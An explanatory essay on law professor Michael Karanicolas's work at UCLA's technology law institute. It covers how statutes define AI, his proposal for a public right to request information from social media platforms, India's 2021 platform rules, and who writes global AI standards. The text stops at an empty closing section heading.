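# Michael Karanicolas on AI regulation and platform governance at UCLA, 2021 to 2024

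## His work at UCLA and how he defines AI

Michael Karanicolas is a law professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, who writes about how governments should regulate online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). From 2021 to 2024 he was the first executive director of the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy (ITLP) at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The university's law and engineering schools run the research center together.

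He came to the subject from human rights work. He spent ten years advocating for freedom of expression, transparency and digital rights, mostly at the Centre for Law and Democracy in Halifax, and led law reform campaigns in more than 20 countries, according to *Michael Karanicolas Joins Schulich Law as James S. Palmer Chair* (2024), from Dalhousie's Schulich School of Law. Much of that work concerned the public's right to see government records. From 2019 to 2021 he was a fellow at Yale's Information Society Project, which studies law and technology, according to his Schulich profile.

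ITLP was still new when he arrived. It opened in January 2020 with a five-year, $10.25 million grant from the philanthropist Brad Jones and three foundations, including the Charles Koch Foundation (UCLA School of Law, *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech*, 2020). Two professors, one from each school, directed it, and the executive director ran it day to day. UCLA's 2020 advertisement for the executive director job listed responsibility for programs, staff, fundraising, budget, symposia and new research projects. Karanicolas also testified to the California State Senate on AI regulation and on platforms' effects on journalism. He joined Dalhousie in January 2025 as a tenured associate professor, and Julia Powles, a technology law scholar from the University of Western Australia, took over at ITLP that May.

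### The main works and their vocabulary

"A FOIA for Facebook," one of his principal writings from the UCLA years, proposes a public right to request information from social media companies. It is modeled on freedom of information (FOI) law, which lets anyone request a public body's records and requires the body to release them unless an exception applies, such as one for personal privacy. The US federal version is the Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA. Many countries also have an information commission, an independent body that promotes openness and hears appeals when an agency refuses a request.

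"Authoritarianism as a Service" (June 2022) criticizes India's 2021 platform rules as an attempt to turn private content moderation into a government weapon. Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or promote what its users post.

"Challenging Minority Rule" (May 2023) argues for AI standards that serve the Majority World, or Global South, meaning the countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere that are home to most of the world's people. One way outside rules reach these countries is the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread because companies find it easier to apply them everywhere or because other states copy them.

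The longest work from this period is a December 2024 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements. The report covers AI in regulatory enforcement, which means detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws that an agency administers. Examples include a tax authority looking for fraud and a securities regulator looking for insider trading.

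Much of the debate about AI in such agencies concerns risk-based regulation, under which requirements get stricter the more harm a system is likely to cause. The usual tool is an impact assessment, in which officials document a system's likely harms before they use it and again later, in case the system or its surroundings have changed. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, the assessment result determines how heavy an agency's obligations are.

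Karanicolas also took part in an empirical study of how privacy regulations relate to software development, which the National Science Foundation funded in 2023. The study aimed to improve both the writing of the rules and compliance with them. Dalhousie University's *Michael Karanicolas* lists the award among his grants. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *ITLP Annual Report 23 24* describes the goal as new models of "proactive privacy enforcement" and names two engineers as collaborators, Yuan Tian of UCLA and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins.

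### Old law and new machines

*Building the Plane While Flying It* (2022) introduced a special issue of the *UCLA Journal of Law & Technology* on governing the digital space. In its abstract, Karanicolas writes that new technology disrupts nearly everything, but that law differs from other fields in relying on precedent and continuity. Lawyers cannot throw out traditional ideas and methods the way people can throw out their VHS tapes, so they have to fit principles from the 18th and 19th centuries to blockchain, social media and algorithmic amplification (software that determines which posts spread). He considers this struggle central to modern scholarship on law and technology.

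The notice for the issue's launch symposium, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Governing the Digital Space* (2022), gives as examples "freedom of the press" and the "meeting of the minds" that makes a contract. Both phrases predate feeds that rank posts by algorithm and users who click "agree" on terms they haven't read.

Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, rejects the idea that law struggles to keep up with technology. The Law and Society Association quotes him as arguing that law helps to establish, build and guide technology, which implies that law is involved from the start. This seems a fair objection to the symposium notice, which contrasts centuries-old concepts with the "breakneck pace of innovation". It is a weaker objection to the abstract, where the difficulty is that lawyers cannot discard their inherited concepts, which would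 remain true even if innovation slowed sharply.

That same spring, Calo (2022) offered a different diagnosis in *The Scale and the Reactor*, attributing part of the trouble to the scholars. He argues that American law professors have struggled to understand new technology and are only now borrowing from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society affect each other. Calo welcomes the borrowing but wants legal scholars to keep saying what ought to be done. Karanicolas does this in nearly everything he wrote at UCLA, ending with a proposal.

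### What counts as AI?

Any law about AI has to define what it covers, including machines that nobody has built yet. In February 2024 Karanicolas gave a talk at the University of California Center Sacramento, *Towards a Framework of Institutional Trust for A.I. Regulatory Enforcement*. His slides quote thirteen definitions of AI before giving his own. They come from statutes and bills, a House of Lords report, an industry group, an engineers' association and several public bodies. Some are close to useless. The engineers' 2016 definition calls AI the activity of "making machines intelligent", which leaves "intelligent" undefined. A Louisiana resolution mentions computer science and datasets that bring problem-solving "directly to consumers", so a model that a tax office uses on its own files would apparently not qualify.

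The better definitions of AI still disagree, and examples make it easier to see how. Suppose a tax agency has three pieces of software. The first is a spreadsheet formula, written by an employee, that flags every expense claim above $10,000. The second is a model that has learned from past audits to give each new tax return a fraud score. The third is a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions.

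| Definition, as the slides quote it | Spreadsheet formula | Fraud-scoring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 2060 | No | Only if it learns from the results of its own scores | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| US defense act of 2019 | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes | Yes |

The Texas definition is the narrowest. A system must either take in data about its environment and act on it or imitate intelligent behavior, and it must also adapt by "analyzing how the environment is affected by prior actions". The formula doesn't meet this definition because it never learns. The fraud model is a closer call. If the agency trains it once on old audits and then freezes it, the model does not learn from the effects of its scores, and a lawyer could argue that it is not AI. The chatbot raises a similar doubt.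 People's ratings of earlier answers may have shaped it during training, but after release it need not learn from the effects of its answers.

The EU's definition depends on whether a system "infers from the input it receives how to generate outputs", including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The computer running the formula doesn't infer in this sense, because an employee worked out in advance how the formula turns a claim into a flag. The fraud model and the chatbot both infer, and the quoted words don't require them to keep learning once they are in use.

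A system qualifies as AI under the 2019 defense act if it either performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight" or can learn from experience and improve when given new data. If an investigator checks every high score before anything happens, the fraud model may well fail the oversight test, but it still qualifies because it learns from data. The formula cannot learn, but a determined reader could argue that it works in unpredictable circumstances because nobody knows what claims will arrive.

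The 2020 act drops learning and oversight from the definition. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which includes a formula that picks out claims for inspection.

In 2022, Karanicolas and the technologist Mallory Knodel wrote a chapter on AI and bias for judges. It was part of an American Association for the Advancement of Science project, with funding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Norman (2024) describes in *AI and the Courts*. They defined AI as "automation that aims to approximate human capability", including through machine learning, in which an algorithm improves itself on training data. This definition is broad enough that even a formula for checking expense claims arguably counts, since clerks once did that work by hand. It also depends on what a system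 *aims* to do, so a court would have to consider what the people who built or bought it intended.

The explanations of technical terms beside the definition are weaker. The slides describe deep learning and active learning as techniques in which a system "learns how to learn", the first with predetermined data sets and the second without. Engineers, however, use "deep learning" to mean training neural networks with many layers, and "active learning" to mean letting a model choose which examples humans should label for it. Judges who took the slides' explanations literally would have trouble following an expert witness, though the main definition does not depend on those explanations.

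### Consistency over precision

By the end of 2024, Karanicolas had stopped looking for the right definition of AI and adopted NIST's. In the ACUS report *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), he notes that most legal definitions share two ideas, learning from data and doing what normally takes human intelligence, but differ substantially beyond that. He concludes that, for institutions, "consistency is more important than precision". He also argues that governance should focus on a system's impacts, which favors a fairly open-ended definition. He chose NIST's partly because agencies already seemed to be taking up its framework for managing AI risk. The definition covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, and he asks readers to interpret it inclusively.

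ACUS had asked for a study of "algorithmic tools", but Karanicolas declined the phrase because it covers everything from a handheld calculator to the operating system on which he was typing. Agencies have used such tools for decades, and hardly anyone objected. He argues that AI is worth regulating because software now complements the judgment of public servants and in some cases replaces it. His concern is this automation rather than "anything inherent in the technology itself".

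There are good reasons to prefer a broad definition. In the tax agency example, the formula and the fraud model can both put a taxpayer under investigation, and she has little reason to care which of them did it. Narrow definitions are also easy to get around. Under the Texas wording, an agency could freeze its model. If a law relied on human oversight alone, the agency could have an employee approve every score without reading the file. A broad definition prevents both workarounds, neither of which makes the taxpayer any safer.

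Karanicolas rejects the term "algorithmic tools" because it covers harmless gadgets, but the NIST definition he adopts, read inclusively, has some trouble excluding them too. A calculator, for example, is a machine that produces outputs for a given objective. Perhaps it lacks autonomy, but the definition allows for "varying levels" of autonomy and sets no minimum. He defends the NIST wording on the grounds that it captures virtually all the tools that cause controversy. That is a reason to think the definition leaves little out, but it doesn't show how much else the definition covers.

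One reply is that a broad definition can cover everything at first, and rules based on impact can then exempt tools like calculators. This works if the initial screening is quick. If every spreadsheet needs a full impact assessment, officials will either be overwhelmed by forms or learn to fill them in without thinking, and it would be hard to keep them from doing the same for other systems.

I find a different problem more troubling for the slogan itself.

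Two agencies can adopt the same definition of AI and still apply it differently if the wording is vague. If one counts its spreadsheets as AI and the other does not, the public cannot compare their lists of AI systems. The consistency Karanicolas wants therefore requires some precision. He seems to accept this elsewhere in the ACUS report, where he complains that words like "fair", "safe" and "explainable" lack a proper operational definition. Rules that target impacts would still have to define exactly which impacts count, though that may well be a better use of effort than defining "AI".

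### The conclusions of the Sacramento talk

Karanicolas ended the talk with three conclusions, none of which depends on exactly what counts as AI. The first is that people should expect more of the public sector than of the private sector. An obvious reason is that taxpayers cannot switch to another tax authority the way customers can leave a bank whose fraud model keeps making mistakes. The difference is smaller for a dominant social media platform, which users may also find hard to leave.

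A former campaigner for open records, he also concluded that transparency and disclosure are important but not sufficient. The ACUS report explains that accountability depends on transparency but also requires that the public have a real chance to affect policy. A taxpayer who learns that a model wrongly flagged her return still needs someone with the power to correct the mistake.

The last conclusion concerns due process, the guarantee that government will follow fair procedures, such as notice and a chance to be heard, before it takes away a person's liberty or property. Karanicolas expects AI to transform the public service so radically that the principles behind this guarantee need rethinking. The fraud score shows why he might be right. If the notice gives the taxpayer only a number, she has nothing to rebut, and a hearing before an official who sees the same number is not much better.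 A skeptic could answer that the old principles already cover the case, since an agency that cannot explain a score has not given reasons. The two positions may be close, because Karanicolas said in 2022 that lawyers cannot simply discard what they inherit. Rethinking due process would then have to mean working out what notice and a hearing require when a machine makes part of the decision.

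## A right to request information from platforms, and India's platform rules

In November 2021, Karanicolas argued that social media companies should meet something close to a government's standard for public access to information, although he expects more of the public sector than of private companies. A second article, in June 2022, was about a government gaining too much control over these companies. He may also have written about platforms for the Columbia Journalism Review, whose author page for him has a short biography from his time at UCLA but lists no articles.

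### From company reports to public requests

Karanicolas argues in the abstract of *A FOIA for Facebook* (2021) that different groups want very different things from transparency. The platforms' own idea of it reflects "a natural drive to manage public perceptions". *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) says that telecommunications companies and social media platforms began publishing transparency reports around 2010. These reports count things like takedown requests, and civil society groups pushed platforms to add detail. But companies still decide what to count and whether to keep reporting. The same paper describes a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by major platforms since 2021.

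Facebook could stop outside researchers from collecting their own data, and they could not always trust the data it gave them. In October 2020 the company ordered two New York University researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, to stop using a tool for studying political ads. It shut down their accounts in August 2021, hours after Edelson said they were studying disinformation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of the EU's database of moderation decisions, cites a 2021 report in The Verge that Facebook had given misinformation researchers inaccurate data.

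During the pandemic and the 2020 US election, platforms labeled or removed posts that they considered false. Karanicolas argues that once companies take responsibility for the truth of what they "host and amplify", they should meet a "quasi-governmental" standard under which data is "open by default". A company would then have to justify refusing a request for a record, and the person asking wouldn't have to give a reason.

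To make this work, he proposes a process for answering requests from the public, since no standard report can cover everything an election reporter or a public health researcher will need. He also proposes a "Facebook Transparency Board", a quasi-independent body that would oversee disclosure decisions and promote openness more broadly, as an information commission does for a government.

### The ICANN precedent

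Karanicolas cites a precedent from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. Under its *Documentary Information Disclosure Policy*, anyone can ask for documents about ICANN's operations, and ICANN promises to release them unless there is "a compelling reason for confidentiality".

Karanicolas knew this policy's faults. ICANN's *Transparency* page lists him as co-rapporteur of a working group on the subject, and his former employer, the Centre for Law and Democracy (2017), complained about the policy's open-ended exceptions and called for binding deadlines. The older policy exempted drafts of every kind of communication. It also let ICANN refuse requests for reasons outside its listed exceptions if ICANN decided that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest.

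The working group made 21 recommendations on the policy, and ICANN (2023) reported that all of them were complete by June 2023. So when Karanicolas recommended the model to Facebook in 2021, ICANN had not finished fixing it. The precedent still shows that a private body can accept information requests from outsiders and keep operating, but it is weaker evidence that such a body will release information it would rather withhold.

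### A journalist's request, step by step

Suppose a journalist in Chennai asks Facebook how many Tamil-language posts it removed in the 30 days before a state election. Facebook has no procedure for answering such requests, so imagine that it has copied ICANN's.

She files by email, and under the process ICANN (2023) adopted that January, staff acknowledge the request within two business days. They must answer within 30 days, or within 60 if they explain the delay. If she files when the removals start to look suspicious, the election may well be over before she hears back, so a request system is better for investigating an election afterward than for covering it as it happens. US agencies are no quicker. FOIA gives them 20 business days, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press* reports that even "simple" requests took more than twice that long on average.

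A bigger obstacle is that the number she wants may not exist yet. ICANN's policy covers documents, and under the older text ICANN need not "create or compile summaries". In a 2017 dispute, ICANN answered two items by saying that they did not seek documents in its possession, according to its *Consideration of Reconsideration Request 17-4*. Facebook presumably stores the date and language of each removal, and an engineer could count the Tamil ones with a short query, but there is no document to release until someone runs it.

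Governments also avoid disclosure this way. Kwoka (2024), in *An Information Commission*, describes a nonprofit that asked US immigration authorities for the anonymized individual data behind their published totals of people under electronic monitoring. After three months, the agency replied that it had found no such records. A FOIA for Facebook would need to require platforms to run reasonable queries, or it would be nearly useless for questions like the journalist's.

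If the count exists, Facebook could call it "confidential business information", which the older ICANN list exempts without requiring proof of harm. Another exception protects information that a government supplied in confidence, which could cover removals Indian officials requested. Staff must then weigh the public interest against the harm, and an election ought to count heavily. In the 2017 dispute, though, ICANN found no circumstances in which the public interest outweighed the harm. Her main advantage is that her question is narrow, because ICANN almost always dismisses broad ones as too burdensome, according to the trade site Domain Name Wire.

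If Facebook refused, it would have to name the exception, give its reasons and explain how to appeal. If only part of a document were exempt, it would redact that part and release the rest. At ICANN, one route of appeal leads to a committee of ICANN's own board. An Indian research group, the Centre for Internet and Society, took that route in 2015 and described its confusion in *Navigating the 'Reconsideration' Quagmire (A Personal Journey of Acute Confusion)*. The Transparency Board would hear the journalist's appeal instead, and if it sided with her, the question would be whether Facebook had to obey.

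### Does the board need binding powers?

*Overseeing Oversight* (Karanicolas and Kwoka, 2022) compares governments' right-to-information systems around the world and concludes that the strongest have an independent body, entirely outside the executive, with the power to order release. The United States has an ombudsman office but no such body. A requester who loses an appeal inside the agency must sue, and Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that courts are so slow and expensive that agencies face almost no risk of consequences.

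However, *More Power to You?*, an article in *Administration & Society*, finds that a commissioner who can only make recommendations is not necessarily less effective than one who can issue binding orders, since much depends on how the office uses its powers. Canada's information commissioner favored binding orders after more than 10,000 investigations. *Strengthening oversight* (2015), from the commissioner's office, points out that an institution that objects to a binding order has to go to court itself, which takes that burden off the requester.

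That argument seems even stronger for Facebook. A minister who ignores a commissioner may have to answer for it in parliament, while a company can wait out the bad press. The journalist would also be unable to sue under FOIA. Yet the board Karanicolas proposed is only "quasi-independent", which falls short of the standard he and Kwoka set for governments a few months later.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, already has something similar for individual posts. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts funded by an independent trust, rules on whether posts should stay up. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, credits the board with increasing transparency and influencing Meta's policies. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* raises the possibility that it is "merely a fig leaf". Meta would find it harder to accept an order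 to publish embarrassing figures than an order to restore one person's post, which does it little harm.

### Privacy, cost, secrets and speech

The Tamil count doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, but other requests would. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has worked on both privacy and transparency, and he told a US Senate subcommittee that privacy interests weigh against some disclosures (Harper, 2022). FOIA mainly targets what agencies themselves do, but Facebook's servers hold private information about billions of people, and applying "open by default" to that information is a frightening idea. The proposal is much safer if it covers only the company's own decisions, such as what it removes and promotes, and excludes users' posts and messages.

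Cost is harder to judge, because the ICANN precedent is so small. ICANN's *DIDP Requests and Responses* lists five requests between early March and April 1, 2026, four of them from the same man, while US federal agencies typically receive more than 800,000 a year. Facebook has billions of users across nearly every country, and some would use requests as a weapon, as partisan organizations in the United States do, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency*. Meta can afford a large disclosure office, but smaller platforms can't. Daphne Keller of Stanford University, who once worked on Google's transparency reports, warned of the burden on them in *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2022). Applying the requirement only to platforms above a certain size would solve most of this problem.

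Trade secrecy is a legitimate reason to withhold some platform records but a pretext for withholding others. Publishing the number of Tamil posts Facebook deleted would not help anyone build a competitor. But if a platform published the exact score at which its software removes a post as spam, spammers would write posts that score just below it. An exception that requires the company to show actual harm would separate these cases better than a blanket exemption for business information.

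US free speech law could be the most serious obstacle. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more likely to accept required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, at least in commercial settings. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to take positions on contested subjects. A request for the number of removals in each language looks much safer than a request for Facebook's reasons for calling certain posts false, although Karanicolas's premise would lead people to ask for those reasons.

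Facebook could avoid the constitutional question by adopting the system voluntarily. Karanicolas seems to have had this in mind, since he offers ICANN's policy as a model "for the platforms to follow". But a company can later abandon a system it adopted voluntarily. Voluntary reporting declined after 2021 for that reason, and the proposal was supposed to replace it with something more durable.

### After Meta dropped its fact-checkers

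In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead. This makes Karanicolas's premise much weaker if it is read literally. If platforms have a duty of openness because they judge what is true, a company that stops judging owes the public less information, and any company that dislikes disclosure has a reason to stop judging.

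The conclusion can still hold if it is based on Meta's power over what people see. Meta still removes posts, ranks what people see and runs the system that decides which notes appear. The Washington Post's *We need a Freedom of Information Act for Big Tech* (2025), which Harvard's Shorenstein Center also published, treats Zuckerberg's announcement as a reason for more disclosure, because a single speech changed what billions of people would read. This power is a better basis than responsibility for truth, because Meta cannot give it up and still run a social network.

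The essay calls for a law that would make technology companies publish some information routinely and answer requests from researchers, journalists and policymakers in predefined categories. Requesters could sue companies that failed to comply. This borrows the part of FOIA that Karanicolas and Kwoka consider broken. The essay also predicts that such a system would work "outside the political fray", which is optimistic given FOIA's record. Kwoka recounts that someone slipped an anonymous note into a refusal sent to a New York Times reporter, saying the document was "probably withheld for political reasons".

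The EU gives fewer people access but enforces it more strongly. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers internal data for studying "systemic risks", including risks to elections. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform can object on grounds such as trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A separate rule gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly accessible data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

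An academic studying a German election can therefore get data that a Transparency Board might never obtain. The Chennai journalist can't use the vetted route, because she doesn't work for a research organization and her election is outside the EU. Vetting also provides privacy protections that public release can't. A sensible system would probably have both, giving counts to anyone who asks and sensitive data to approved researchers.

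### India's 2021 rules

All these schemes depend on someone having the power to give platforms orders. In *Authoritarianism as a Service* (2022), Karanicolas considers what happens when a government that wants to silence its critics has that power.

Under the safe harbor in India's Information Technology Act, platforms are not liable for what users post if they act as neutral conduits and follow the government's "due diligence" rules. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, argues in *The Regulatory Pincer Choking Digital Expression* that the 2021 Information Technology Rules sped up the erosion of this protection by expanding what platforms must do to keep it. The digital rights group EFF points out that platforms must put government-written content rules into their own user agreements, and that some of the content categories are vague. As first issued, the 2021 rules gave platforms 36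 hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India have heavier duties. They must appoint a compliance officer who lives there and whom the authorities can hold personally liable for the company's failures. They must also publish monthly reports on complaints. Large messaging services must be able to identify the first sender of a message. Brookings' *New intermediary rules jeopardize the security of Indian internet users* criticizes this requirement as a threat to encryption that may drive criminals to other apps.

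Karanicolas argues that, in combination, these duties turn private moderation into "a cudgel to target government critics". If officials prosecute a critic for a post they dislike, a judge will ask whether the constitution protects what she wrote. They can instead tell the platform that the post is unlawful. If the company leaves it up, it could lose its legal immunity and an employee in India could be jailed, so it will usually delete the post. To the critic, this looks like a company enforcing its terms of service, and no judge has considered her rights.

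He accepts that other countries also practice "jawboning", in which officials pressure platforms to do what they want, but says that India goes far beyond any comparable democracy. Germany's 2017 network enforcement law also set short removal deadlines, with fines of up to €50 million, but it covered only speech that was already criminal and relied mainly on users' complaints. India's mixture of vague categories, government notices and personal liability does seem worse.

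The Indian government said the rules would empower ordinary users by giving them a named officer to complain to when a platform ignored abuse or removed a post unfairly. It said it would demand the identity of a message's first sender only for serious offenses, and only where less intrusive means would not work. This defense is partly persuasive, because foreign platforms had often been indifferent to Indian users' complaints, and Karanicolas also wants companies to answer to the people they affect. But the government could require a complaints officer without vague speech rules or threats of personal liability, so its defense covers the least controversial part of the rules.

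### Courts and amendments up to 2026

In 2021 the Bombay and Madras High Courts suspended parts of the rules that subjected online news publishers to a code of ethics and government oversight. The government nevertheless created appeal committees in 2022, whose members it appoints, to review platforms' moderation decisions. In 2023 it gave itself the power to set up a fact-check unit that would identify false statements about the central government's business. A platform that left up a post the unit had identified as false risked losing its safe harbor.

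The government's lawyers argued that the unit banned nothing, because a platform could keep the post and defend it in court. Platforms could legally do that, but few companies would take on a lawsuit over a stranger's post. The Bombay High Court at first split on the question, as Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan recount in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*. A third judge broke the tie in September 2024, and the court struck down the provision.

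A year later, in a different case, the Karnataka High Court ruled for the government. It rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms, and X appealed. In February 2026 the government cut the standard time for obeying a takedown order from 36 hours to three, which leaves companies very little time to get legal advice or dispute an order. It also added rules on AI-generated content. Further draft amendments followed in late March, and Lakra (2026), in *Further on the Road to Control*, argues that they target dissent, extend executive control over speech and weaken fact-checking. Events since 2022 have mostly borne out Karanicolas's warning, though the fact-check ruling shows that some constitutional scrutiny remains.

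### Answering to the public without answering to the state

*A FOIA for Facebook* proposes letting the public demand information about moderation, while *Authoritarianism as a Service* opposes letting a government demand the moderation itself. The two articles are compatible only if the law keeps these powers separate. For example, a Transparency Board could order Facebook to release a count of deleted posts without having any say over which posts Facebook deletes.

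They could conflict over enforcement. To enforce the board's orders, a legislature would most obviously threaten to remove a disobedient platform's legal immunity, which is how India enforces its rules. In her Senate testimony, Keller raised concerns about tying immunity to transparency duties. India's rules require monthly reports as well as takedowns, so the same regulation can combine disclosure duties with censorship. Fines from a regulator independent of the government would be safer, and the board's members should not owe their jobs to a minister or to Meta.

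The journalist in Chennai would learn most by asking next how many of those Tamil posts Facebook removed at officials' request. India's rules on blocking online content require such requests to stay confidential, and a board that Meta set up could not override Indian law. Karanicolas ends the India article by arguing that the country could lead the world in holding platforms publicly accountable if it put human rights and democracy first. India already has some of the institutions it would need, since its Right to Information Act of 2005 created information commissions that can order public bodies to release records. Publishing the number of takedown requests each ministry sends would be an easy first step.

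## Who writes AI standards, and how national models differ

India wrote its own platform rules, but most countries use AI under rules and technical standards that other governments wrote. Karanicolas argues in the abstract of *Challenging Minority Rule* that the United States, the European Union and China are best placed to shape global AI standards, and that they represent "a relatively homogenous set of global interests". He calls their attempts at binding rules laudable, but thinks the world would be better served if a wider range of people helped to set the standards. He considers the views of people in the Majority World essential.

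The essay appeared in the UCLA Law Review in May 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. That October, Karanicolas chaired a session on the same subject at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Searching for Standards*, he wanted to discuss how AI affects people "outside of this privileged minority".

### How one place's rules reach another

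Suppose health agencies in Germany and Ghana both want to buy software that recommends how many hours of home care a disabled patient should receive each week. EU rules could reach patients in Ghana through the Brussels Effect, either de facto, if the vendor sells its EU version there too, or de jure, if Ghana's parliament copies the EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add that EU norms can also spread through the International Organization for Standardization, where the EU generally has significant influence.

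Dalhousie also lists the California Effect among the essay's keywords. The name comes from California's strict limits on car emissions, which other states adopted and carmakers often met nationwide. *A California Effect for Artificial Intelligence* explores how the state could regulate AI so that companies would follow its rules elsewhere too.

Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who named the Brussels Effect, lists five conditions for it. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move abroad, such as sales to local consumers, and companies must find it costly to make different versions for different markets. Ghana's market is too small, and so is Singapore's, even though Singapore is rich. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told the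 Kyoto session that Meta might hold back a product from the EU but would not abandon that market, whereas some technology companies might leave Singapore if it passed something like the AI Act.

The home-care software shows a limit of the de facto route. Software is easier to split into versions than a car, so the company could keep detailed records of each recommendation in Germany and drop them in Ghana. Even if it sold one version everywhere, the AI Act requires data suited to the place where the company intends customers to use the system. The company could meet that requirement with data from German patients, many of whom live alone, and the tool could still misjudge a Ghanaian patient who lives with four relatives. Okolo and Raji (2026) say in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that systems trained on Western data frequently fail to account for local conditions elsewhere.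 This is probably the best argument for Karanicolas's position, because the exported rule can work as intended and still not protect the people it reaches.

### Who has been writing the policies

LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reports on a review that the think tanks New America and the Igarapé Institute prepared for the G20. Of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 through 2023, two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China. Only 7 percent came from Latin America and Africa, where more than a quarter of the world's people live.

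Seven percent of 500 is about 35 documents. But in Kyoto, Tomiwa Ilori of the University of Pretoria cited a count of at least 466 AI governance initiatives that refer to Africa. His figure included reports, projects and organizations, and he said the region had no major treaty or law on AI and only two or three policies. Neither count is a reliable measure of influence, because the two differ so widely and because a voluntary guideline counts as much as a binding statute.

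LaForge gives a better reason to care who writes the rules, which is that countries have different concerns about AI. Those with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, such as weapons, disinformation or loss of human control. Developing countries worry more about "missed use", or losing the benefits of AI in farming, health and education. A licensing system for AI models that might suit Brussels or Beijing could stifle local startups in Nairobi or create new risks to human rights there.

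### Are the three powers alike?

The United States, the EU and China regulate AI in different ways, so "homogenous" at first seems a strange word for them. The EU sorts systems by risk, the United States still has no general AI law, and Chinese agencies regulate one type of algorithm at a time. *AI Regulation Paradigms and the Struggle over Control Rights* lists Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A 2023 essay in the Taipei Times says that China is also protecting censorship and the Communist Party's monopoly on power. It calls the three powers "digital empires" that offer competing models and try to export them.

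Karanicolas's phrase describes the three powers' interests, however, and governments with different rules can have similar interests. The US, the EU and China can all regulate without much fear that companies will leave, and all would like other countries to follow them. The EU's industrial position is different, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so European regulators, like Ghanaian ones, deal mostly with foreign products. China is also hard to group with the other two, since Okolo and Raji seem to count it as part of the Global Majority, and it has about 1.4 billion of the roughly 2.2 billion people in the three powers. Karanicolas's claim is more convincing about bargaining power than about shared interests.

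It also leaves out the companies. In *The Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), Chinmayi Arun, whom Karanicolas thanks in his essay, argues that looking only at states hides the industry's own influence on regulation at home and abroad. She wants states to harmonize their laws in the public interest so they can resist that influence together. If she is right, giving Ghana a say in standards alongside the EU would achieve little while the same few companies lobbied both.

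### Does a seat for a government give its people a voice?

The Majority World doesn't have a single set of interests either. LaForge's "missed use" is a reason to adopt AI faster. According to CITAP's *AI governance for the majority world*, Arun suggested that a Majority World view might put preventing violence and protecting minorities ahead of free speech and innovation, which could well mean adopting AI more slowly. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024) research, many of the harms depend on power rather than geography, and also affect marginalized communities in Europe and North America. Marginalized people in different countries may therefore have more in common with each other than with powerful people in their own.

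In his abstract, Karanicolas asks for the perspectives of "the people" of the Global South, which is wiser than asking for those of their governments. India's platform rules show that a government can speak for the Majority World abroad while silencing critics at home. But he still needs a way to choose those people. National bodies hold the seats in international standards organizations, and experts need someone to pay for years of time and travel to meetings. Companies can afford that more easily than a patients' group in Accra.

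In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, an essay in the same volume, Solow-Niederman (2023) argues that standards embody political choices. Admitting this may weaken them, she argues, because their appeal comes from seeming to offer a single best formula that works anywhere. Including more participants in the process would make the choices more visible, but it might then produce several regional standards instead of one better global standard. That could be an improvement for Ghana, though not for a small company trying to sell in ten countries.

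Some people in poorer countries would rather borrow Europe's rules. *Europe Won't Dictate the Terms on Global AI*, an essay in NorvanReports, asks why anyone should protest if Europe will do the hard work on such a difficult problem. That is a reasonable question for a government with few specialists. By contrast, *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, calls the effect "regulatory imperialism" and blames it for imposing European priorities. This resembles Karanicolas's argument, but he wants more people to write binding rules, while ITIF's main complaint is that the rules hold back innovation.

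*Brussels Side-Effect* argues that the AI Act has considerable limitations in protecting fundamental rights, and that countries that copy it may end up with weaker protection.

### What has changed since 2023

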